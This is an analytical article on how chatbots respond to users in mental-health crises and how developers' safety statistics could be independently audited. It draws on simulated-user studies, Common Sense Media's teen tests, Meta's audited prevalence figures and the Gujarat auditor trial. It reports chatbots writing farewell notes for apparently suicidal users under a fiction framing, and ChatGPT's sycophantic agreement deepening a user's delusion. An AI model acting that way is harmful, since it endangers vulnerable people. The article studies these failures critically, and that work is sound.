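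These results are good evidence of improvement, because neither a new detection classifier nor a change in ChatGPT's users could have produced them. They are weaker evidence of its size. The fall from 69% to 36% is a 48% reduction, and the fall from 82% to 2% is a 98% reduction. OpenAI's figure of 65% for psychosis and mania falls between the two, as would almost any large improvement. OpenAI's estimate also uses the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as its baseline, and that version was already better than GPT-4o on the company's own measure.

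### When a crisis looks like a writing task

Recent models still often agree to write fiction about suicide when details suggest that the story is about the user's own death. Transluce counts this as a grey area. Novelists write about suicide too, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would refuse legitimate ones. The few remaining cases in which models helped someone prepare for death were mostly similar, such as help with farewell notes to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are not good at detecting the distress behind such requests and "they'll still help with the task".

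Chatbot replies increasingly contain both help and harm. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note. This is some improvement on older systems, which more often produced the harmful material without expressing concern, but it is hard to grade. A grader that looks mainly for a crisis line will pass such a reply. So will one that gives credit when a reply meets only part of a criterion, which was the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found in their graders.

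In real traffic, a detection classifier may miss such requests, so a developer could report a large drop in failures while failures of this kind stayed as common as before. Transluce avoided this problem because it had written the users' profiles and so knew which users were suicidal.

### The app and the developer interface

Most outside researchers test a model through its API, the interface that software companies use to build products with the model. People in crisis mostly use an app, where the company may add instructions, filters, memory and crisis banners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models' behavior in the API and the app. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the app.

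This makes API results a better guide to the apps than one might have feared, at least for recent models. The older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were no longer available in their companies' apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and it notes that they may have behaved differently in the apps. The figures of 69% to 82% therefore do not measure what ChatGPT's users saw in 2024 or 2025.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran a smaller comparison and, unlike Transluce, found ChatGPT's app safer than its API. Adversarial requests got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model in 2% of attempts and those of Google's Gemini in 62%, with no improvement in a newer Gemini release. Meta AI's app blocked harmful requests before the model could respond. The difference in method may explain the disagreement with Transluce. A filter can stop an explicit request for a method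 of self-harm, but it has little to detect when a user calmly says that the neighbours are sending signals through the radio.

An outside result for "GPT-5" also means little without the date of the test and the interface used. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API. They used 14 opening messages, several of them suggesting mania, psychosis or belief in a conspiracy, and had another model continue each conversation for 20 turns. When they repeated the GPT-5 test through the API, they saw what the paper's website calls "a complete reversal of behavior" between August and October. With only 14 conversations, chance could account for part of the change.

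### Conversations that build up

Some failures appear only after several exchanges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies these failures with SIM-VAIL, a system in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and another judges the chatbot. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

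The simulated user had instructions to draw out a failure, and the conversation ended when it decided it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine chatbots. Scores worsened as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers attribute much of the risk to behaviour that is normally supportive. For example, reassurance helps many people, but it can feed the fears of someone who needs it again every few minutes.

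To validate the judge, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. By that standard the judge is as good as a clinician, but the standard is low because the clinicians often disagreed. Their intraclass correlation was 0.31, about the same as the best value in the Stanford study of three psychiatrists. The judge agreed better with a clinician on whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.73, but that clinician was one of the study's authors. Another author works at Microsoft AI, whose chatbot was not among the nine.

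Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at 1.02, compared with 3.02 for GPT-5. Because Anthropic's models had also played the user and the judge, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02, and they concluded that favouritism could not explain its lead. The retest doesn't establish that, because the 3.02 comes from the test that Anthropic's models ran. GPT-5 would have to test the other chatbots too before anyone could compare the scores. Favouritism is less likely to explain the trend from older to newer models, because that trend also appears within OpenAI's and Google's families.

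Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested chatbots, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, in a long conversation with a single simulated user. Futurism reports that they based the user, "Lee", on published case studies and the advice of psychiatrists who had treated patients after chatbot-related crises. Lee was depressed and withdrawn, had no history of psychosis or mania, and held one central delusion about the nature of reality. According to 404 Media, GPT-5.2 and Claude were the safest, while Grok and Gemini were the worst.

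The safer models also became more cautious as the conversation continued, so longer tests widened the gap between them and the less safe models. The study, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), concludes that short tests can underestimate the danger of some systems and miss improvements in others. It used one invented person, who can't represent everyone with a delusion, but like Transluce and SIM-VAIL, it found that OpenAI's later models handle delusions better than GPT-4o did.

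### DistressBench and the missing next step

Recent models tend to score well on tests of whether they avoid harm, but they score lower on tests of whether they do everything a clinician would want. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from ten companies on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has its own rubric, unlike in VERA-MH, which applies one rubric to every conversation. The rubrics average about ten criteria, and a clinician weighted each criterion by importance. Three language models voted on whether the reply met each one.

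The median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best satisfied 88.4%. Models rarely moralised or wrote anything harmful, with median scores of 98.2% and 94.5% for avoiding these faults. They did much worse at calming the situation (46.0%) and at including a safety disclaimer (8.3%).

In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one action that the clinician had specified for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these incomplete replies still offered a route to human help, but 18% did not, which is about 6% of all the recognised crises. In some of those cases the model had offered help earlier in the conversation, so about 2% of the recognised crises contained no offer at all.

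Rein and colleagues score only the chatbot's last reply, because it is the one the user is left with. This is defensible when the user is still in danger, but it penalises a chatbot that gave a crisis line two messages earlier and did not repeat it. The test also favours longer replies, which have room to meet more of the criteria.

The clinicians' example answers scored 98.7%, but the gap between that score and the chatbots' scores overstates how far the chatbots fall short of a clinician. A language model drafted each example answer from the finished rubric and a clinician then revised the draft, while the chatbots never saw the rubric. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

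They work for Scale AI. Meta, which made the three highest-scoring models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. A second panel of entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking, so the choice of judges doesn't explain Meta's lead. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, down from 88.4% for the older Muse Spark 1.2, so a new version can be worse at this than the one it replaces.

### ChatGPT for Teens

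On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, filters and features for the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an unacceptable risk. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. It tested in the app itself, so its results are more realistic than those of API tests.

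Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts, sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, contained each element.

| Element of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
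| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is harder to dismiss, and most of it came from topics other than suicide and self-harm. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For suicide and self-harm, the share with any resource stayed at 88%. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, 13% did.

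Yet the clinical reviewers thought much of the content was sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count, recognised her near-fainting and fluttering heartbeat as dangerous, and told her to talk to her mother and a paediatrician. Counting hotline referrals would not capture the quality of that advice. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them, and these would count as successes.

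Common Sense Media can't be confident that the teen settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. It also didn't calculate how well its testers agreed. Its earlier assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found a similar pattern across several companies' chatbots, which handled explicit mentions of suicide better than before but could not safely deal with the full range of mental illness.

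### The test of parental alerts

OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects a serious risk. Common Sense Media tested this on more than a dozen new accounts. Testers posed as one suicidal teenager, one who harmed herself and two with eating disorders. They wrote explicitly about these conditions for five minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

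Older test accounts did trigger alerts. Before the launch, an account that had sent hundreds of crisis prompts over several weeks triggered two, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another such account triggered two, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

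OpenAI gave Common Sense Media another explanation, that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also blamed a possible technical delay, and that its employees review flagged content before a parent is notified. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, which counts against the linking time as an explanation but not against a technical delay.

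The test can't show which explanation is right, because the accounts were newly linked and also had no history of sensitive conversations. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking an account, using it only for homework for a month, and then disclosing a suicide plan. If an alert arrived, the lack of sensitive history was not what prevented alerts in the original test. The distinction hardly matters for a parent who links an account during an emergency, since under either explanation no alert would come in the first hours.

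Engadget notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the Common Sense Media institute that ran these tests. If the funding had any influence, it would probably have made the results more favorable to OpenAI.

### Why the verdicts differ

Transluce reports large improvements, while Common Sense Media wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT. Both can be right, because Transluce compared new models with old ones and Common Sense Media compared a product for children with a fixed standard. That standard requires a 95% pass rate on the most severe harms, which Common Sense Media calls Red Lines. A chatbot whose pass rate on those harms rose from 40% to 88% would show a large improvement over the older model but still fail the standard.

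The choice of what counts as help matters just as much. DistressBench and the teen assessment both have alarming headline figures, but with a looser standard both fall to a similar level:

| Test | Stricter standard | Replies that fail it | Looser standard | Replies that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues, recognised crises | Every action the clinician specified for getting help | 35% | Any route to human help in the last reply | About 6% |
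| Common Sense Media, after the launch | A hotline, a professional or a medical resource | 26% | Any of these, or a trusted adult | At most 6% |

The looser standard may not be the right one. The suicidal 14-year-old in Common Sense Media's test lived with an abusive father, so "talk to a trusted adult" might be useless or dangerous advice for her. Either way, when a company reports that failures have fallen by 65%, readers need to know which of these standards it used.

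### From simulated users to real ones

Simulations can't check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, because the researchers decide how many simulated users are suicidal. Simulations also can't verify a reduction in failures in real traffic, because the reduction depends on the mix of conversations. For example, an old model might fail in 80% of difficult crisis conversations and 5% of ordinary ones, and a new model in 20% and 4%. A test of only difficult conversations would show a 75% reduction in failures. In real traffic, the reduction would be 72% if half of the crisis conversations were difficult, but 45% if one in 20 were. Only the developer can measure this proportion, and its figure may be wrong if its classifier misses coded messages.

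Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed a real user's conversations with ChatGPT in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The user, a Canadian named Allan Brooks, talked to ChatGPT for about three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Adler ran the transcript through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had earlier released for studying emotional conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

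OpenAI therefore had tools that could have drawn attention to this conversation. But Adler analysed it because it had gone badly, and a single case chosen that way can't show how many other users had a similar experience or whether later models made such conversations rarer. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because the same classifiers might flag many messages in a harmless chat with someone excited about a first novel.

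On 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its estimates, Adler argued in an opinion article for *The New York Times* that the public deserved proof of the improvement, not just the company's word. He objected that OpenAI had given the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis without figures for earlier months. OpenAI could partly meet this demand by running the classifiers it had already released on random samples of conversations from before and after an update, and publishing both rates. Those classifiers make mistakes too, but outsiders can measure their error rates by running them on conversations that clinicians have labelled.

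## What would an independent audit have to check?

If OpenAI ran its released classifiers on conversations from before and after an update, readers would still have to trust that the samples were random and complete. An independent auditor working inside the company could check this. But audits vary widely in depth, and a misleading figure can pass a shallow one.

### Three audits of one percentage

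Suppose a developer announces that bad replies have fallen by 65%, because its grader rejected 300 of 1,500 replies before an update and 105 of 1,500 afterwards.

In an audit of the calculation, the auditor checks whether the company's records contain these numbers, recomputes the percentage from the stored grades, looks for data lost between systems, and confirms the 65%.

An audit of the measurement would check the grades. Clinicians might read a random sample of the replies and find that the grader caught 90% of the bad ones before the update but only 50% afterwards. If the grader never rejected a good reply, the true number of bad replies would be about 333 before the update and 210 after it, a reduction of 37%. The auditor would also test the detection classifier and the sampling.

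To check validity, an auditor tests whether the failure rate reflects harm by comparing it with evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's taxonomy, such as a survey of users. The 37% might be accurate even if users in crisis are no better off, or much of the harm might occur in conversations the taxonomy leaves out.

Accounting firms are well equipped to check the calculations, but an audit also needs clinicians to check the grades and researchers to check validity by asking users how they are.

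### What the developer has to keep

An auditor who arrives a year after an update can check only what the developer has kept.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the classifier, grader and taxonomy | Whether the baseline and the later figure used the same definitions |
| Thresholds, with the date of each change | Whether the classifier flagged fewer conversations only because the developer raised the bar |
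| A random sample of all traffic, including unflagged conversations | How many crises the classifier missed |
| The sampling code and a list of exclusions | Whether the sample represents the product's users |
| A log of routing changes and other safeguards | Whether the new model or something else reduced the failures |
| The old model's replies | Whether today's clinicians would judge them as the grader did |
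| A dated analysis plan | Whether the developer chose the comparison after seeing the results |

With working copies of the old and new classifiers, the auditor can also do a parallel run.

The routing log matters because OpenAI has started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Suppose one model fails in 30% of crisis conversations and another in 5%. If the developer raises the safer model's share of these conversations from 20% to 80%, the overall failure rate drops from 25% to 10%. Users benefit, but the developer can't attribute the 60% reduction to retraining, because neither model has changed.

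An auditor would need the analysis plan to check that the developer didn't pick its comparison after seeing the results, since the other records wouldn't show this. A developer with three risk areas, two units of counting and four possible baseline months has 24 comparisons to pick from. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant improvement. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance would be lower. Specifying the comparison in a plan written before the update removes the problem.

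The auditor also has to draw the sample, since a developer that supplies one could leave out the worst conversations. The developer could first give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of conversation numbers, which would no longer match if anyone altered the list. The auditor would then pick numbers at random. To check that the list was complete to begin with, the auditor could compare its length with the traffic the developer's servers recorded.

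More efficient sampling requires more records. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Each day, its system draws a random sample in which risky and widely seen content is more likely to be selected. A language model labels the sample using a written prompt, and the company validates the model's labeling on a "gold set" of items with trusted labels.

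As in stratified sampling, the estimate is unbiased if each item has the right weight. An item with a one in 100 chance of being selected, for example, counts as 100 views. An auditor therefore needs each day's selection probabilities. The auditor also needs every version of the prompt, because rewording it can change the labels as much as switching classifiers would.

### What EY checked at Meta

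Social media companies have published figures on rare harms for years, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired the accounting firm EY to examine some of its figures. Meta defines prevalence as the percentage of views that showed content violating its rules. Reviewers label a sample of views, and Meta reports a range with 95% confidence, such as 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. When violations are too rare for a precise estimate, it reports only an upper limit. Meta assumes that harm is proportional to views, and it excludes private conversations from the metric.

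Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) contains both the figures and EY's opinion on them. In the last quarter of 2021, content that broke the rules on suicide and self-injury made up at most 0.05% of views on each platform. An upper limit like this can hide a large change, since it would be correct whether the true share was 0.04% or 0.01%.

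Meta's assessment took 21 months from announcement to publication. Sarang (2020) announced the plan in August 2020 in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*. Meta selected EY in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022. OpenAI took about 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so an audit at that pace would describe a chatbot that most people no longer used.

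Meta gave EY the data and documents it needed and let it question dozens of employees, according to Sarang in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. EY inspected records and recalculated figures. Meta (2022) lists the controls that EY assessed, including a rule that Meta compute each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and investigate any deviation above 0.1%.

EY concluded that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects". It expressly gave no assurance about Meta's policies or how Meta identified and labelled violating content, and it gave no opinion on the appendix in which Meta explains its sampling and labelling. If reviewers had wrongly passed half of the self-harm posts in the sample, both programs would have produced the same wrong percentage, and EY's opinion could still have been correct.

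EY therefore audited the calculation. It acknowledged that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. It also noted that when Meta changes its policies or methods, the effect appears in the period of the change, so figures from two quarters may be based on different definitions.

Such an effect can be large. In Meta's later *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. This explanation implies that the earlier figures were probably too low.

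In the same report, Meta wrote that it had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next one, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Those models may explain the fall, but a change in how Meta labelled the samples could also have contributed. An auditor could find out by having the old and new methods label the same views.

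The number of reviewers is unclear. The 2022 document says at least two people review every sample, but Meta's website says it "may have two people review a sample". An auditor of the measurement would look up how many people labelled each item.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which is the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. To estimate it, reviewers label a sample of videos. When YouTube introduced the rate in April 2021, it reported 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% below the same quarter of 2017. YouTube warned that broadening a policy could raise the rate, because more videos would then count as violations.

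YouTube's single rate is hard to compare with Meta's separate rates for each policy. A combined rate can also fall because one common violation becomes rarer, even if videos that encourage suicide become more common. A chatbot developer would create the same problem by combining missing helplines and dangerous instructions in one failure rate.

Outsiders can catch some errors without any access by comparing two disclosures of the same number. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) compares the number of child sexual exploitation reports that platforms claim to have sent with the number the American clearinghouse says it received. It also compares past figures across successive versions of a company's data files. A mismatch proves that something is wrong, but matching figures can both contain the same mistake.

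Companies sometimes publish such corrections themselves. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that in February 2021 the company revised its reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%. OpenAI's scores for the August version of GPT-5 also changed between documents, but no log entry explains why.

### What users told Meta

In the quarter that EY examined, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% of views. Tennessee's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta contrasts this range with an internal survey in which 28.3% of users reported witnessing bullying on Instagram in the past seven days and 8.1% reported being its target. Tennessee argues that the published figures misled the public because most bullying content doesn't break Instagram's rules.

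Part of the large gap between the percentages comes from their units, since one counts views and the other counts users. If 0.055% of views show bullying, a person who sees 605 posts in a week, or about 86 a day, has a 28.3% chance of seeing at least one bullying post. Real exposure is uneven, so the average person would have to see more posts for the same share of users to encounter bullying. A tiny share of views can still reach a large share of users, just as a small share of ChatGPT's messages can involve many people.

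The definitions differ as well. A slide deck by Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, contains the survey's questions. A user who had seen someone insult or exclude another person could answer yes to the bullying question. The survey also covered private messages, which Meta's prevalence figure excludes. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% had received them in direct messages or chats. EY could have recalculated the prevalence figure correctly without finding any of these differences.

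Meta has disputed the value of such surveys. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. People do misremember, and only 67.5% of the respondents finished the 2021 survey. The deck's most striking result, that 51.6% had experienced at least one issue in a week, also needs careful interpretation because the issues included app crashes and seeing too many advertisements.

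In testimony that Tennessee obtained during its investigation, Meta's former director of engineering said he believed the company's leaders had emphasised prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety. That was his opinion of their motives, but the numbers show more clearly that a company can count its rule violations correctly while users have many bad experiences that the rules don't cover.

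Meta's survey was large and well designed for tracking progress. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000. Each person answered questions about five issues, chosen at random from 22. Meta surveyed ordinary users and a holdout group that had not received recent well-being changes, and it chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Compared with the holdout group, ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less difficulty posting, but more worries about data privacy.

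A chatbot developer that releases an update to some users before others could ask both groups whether the chatbot had recently made them feel worse or discouraged them from seeking help. With users' consent, an auditor could also compare their answers with the classifier's flags. If 1,000 people said they had told the chatbot they wanted to die, and the classifier had flagged 600 of them, it had probably missed many of the other 400. Some of those 400 might have misremembered, so clinicians would have to read their conversations.

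The question of definitions also arises in a dispute about hate speech. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the advocacy group Online Hate Prevention Institute, notes that Facebook removed 79% less hate speech after Meta changed its approach in January 2025, while reported prevalence hardly changed. The institute concludes that either users would never have seen the removed posts or the metric misses much of the harm.

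But Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules that month. Posts that no longer break the rules aren't counted in removals or prevalence, however many people see them. A chatbot developer could similarly lower its reported failure rate by deleting a type of bad reply from its taxonomy, and an audit of the calculation would find no error.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Meta chose its own auditor. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting a company do this can corrupt an audit even when the auditor measures something physical, such as smoke. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013.

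Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Economists and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned 473 plants either to this system or to a reformed one. Under the reform, auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then did "back-checks", repeating a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

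Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the reform were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reform, so lack of skill can't have been the main reason for the false readings. Plants under the reform also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

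The trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. It is still the best evidence that an auditor's incentives can affect the reported numbers as much as the auditor's methods do.

Back-checks could work even better for chatbots than for smokestacks, because stored conversations don't change. Emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor and an engineer can both be honest and get different readings. With chatbots, a second panel of clinicians can read the same conversations as the first, without knowing its verdicts. However, clinicians' judgments of what makes a good reply differ far more than instrument readings of particulates, so the auditor would have to know how often two honest panels differ before treating a difference as a sign of bias.

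Randomly assigning auditors would work less well for chatbots. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of qualified auditors, whereas there are few large chatbot developers and few organisations that can evaluate them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report about one developer may worry about losing access to its next model, even if a central fund pays the evaluator's fee. Accurate audits also had consequences in Gujarat because the regulator could punish plants that exceeded a legal limit. There is no comparable limit on how often a chatbot may fail a person in crisis.

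### The access that evaluators get now

Transluce's evaluation is an example of what developers currently allow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each signed a legal agreement with Transluce, which has published a template of it. Transluce also published a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It describes the conditions Transluce worked under and how they may have affected its independence, access and the transparency of its results.

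Publishing an audit's terms helps readers judge its results. The terms should show whether the developer could delay or veto publication, whether any money was paid, and whether the developer could change the system during the test. But a disclosure standard doesn't ensure that the terms are good, since an evaluator could meet it by truthfully reporting that the company had paid for the work and seen the questions in advance.

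Transluce tested the models with simulated users, so the agreements also didn't produce an audit of OpenAI's crisis figures. Auditing those figures would require the kind of access to internal records that EY had at Meta, and clinicians to judge the conversations.

OpenAI says its outside testing includes methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. It has described the confidentiality and publication terms for this work and calls outside assessment a protection against "self-confirmation". A methodology review of the crisis figures could cover the taxonomy, the classifier and the grader. To detect missed cases, reviewers would need a random sample of traffic as well as a description of the method.

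The industry's own guidance focuses on dangers other than crisis failures. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI developers, says third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence. It discusses them as a complement, "where appropriate", to developers' own assessments of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. A developer could follow this guidance fully without letting outsiders check how often its chatbot fails suicidal users.

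### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, comes closest to addressing crisis conversations. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have had to maintain a protocol for suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services, and publish details of it. From July 2027, they must report the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. They must also describe their protocols and use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

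The law as passed doesn't require a failure rate, and a high referral count may only mean that a chatbot refers everyone. An earlier draft would have made operators report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, but legislators removed that requirement. The referral counts will still be useful as a second source, because a crisis line with a dedicated link for the chatbot's users could compare its own numbers with the developer's. The two won't match exactly, since many people ignore a referral.

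As introduced in 2025, a second Californian measure, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This could help people find qualified auditors and make it harder for bad ones to keep working. The measure doesn't require chatbot developers to hire an auditor or publish crisis figures.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits at least once a year, but only for online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates the service or a search function within it. Designated companies must assess serious risks to users' physical and mental well-being and take measures against them, and the audits check their compliance.

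An auditor under this law could well examine crisis figures if a company cited a 65% reduction as proof that its measures worked. But the law doesn't require the company to calculate such a figure, so an auditor could approve its risk assessment without one. The company selects and pays the auditor. The Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long a firm may audit the same company, but unlike the reform in Gujarat, it doesn't provide for random assignment or central payment of auditors.

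The EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, including by giving outside evaluators appropriate access. The code always requires them to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A chatbot that strengthens a user's delusion might raise questions of manipulation, but failing to detect a user's suicide risk fits none of the four.

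### Developers' objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to an audit. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and an audit shows these conversations to strangers. Removing names doesn't solve this, since a conversation that mentions someone's divorce, workplace and small town can still identify them. Clinicians can limit leaks by reading the conversations on the developer's premises, on computers without an internet connection, and taking away only their labels and totals, though they are still strangers reading the conversations.

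Asking users for consent deals with that problem but makes the sample less representative. Suppose 20% of users agree, and the chatbot fails 5% of the users in crisis in that group but 10% in the rest. If both groups have crises equally often, the true failure rate is 9%, nearly double what the auditor finds. To show whether the groups differ, the developer could run its classifier and grader on both and give the auditor only the totals. However, the automated systems may miss the same kinds of cases in both groups.

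Clinicians would need about 2,700 hours to review a stratified sample of 32,500 users at five minutes each. At an assumed $150 an hour, the review would cost roughly $400,000. OpenAI can afford that, but a small companion app may not be able to. A smaller company could accept a wider margin of error, share an auditor with others or have only its chatbot's replies checked.

Developers also worry that each outsider with access adds a way for data or trade secrets to leak. But an audit of crisis figures needs less access than many other safety tests. The auditor has to run the classifier, the grader and the old model on chosen conversations, and can do so on the developer's machines without taking copies. The developer can log every query, but it shouldn't be able to see which conversations the auditor plans to recheck, or it could prepare for them.

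The last objection is that publishing the details of the test could undermine it. Some users could learn to avoid detection if they knew the exact threshold or the phrases that trigger a flag, and a developer could train its next model on the test conversations if they were published. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators document their methods and uncertainties but withhold details that would enable misuse or undermine the evaluation. For a crisis audit, the public report could give the date of each threshold change and its effect on the number of flags, while the auditor keeps the threshold itself confidential. The sample sizes, the error rates and the clinicians' level of agreement would not help anyone evade the classifier, so a developer has no security reason to keep them secret.
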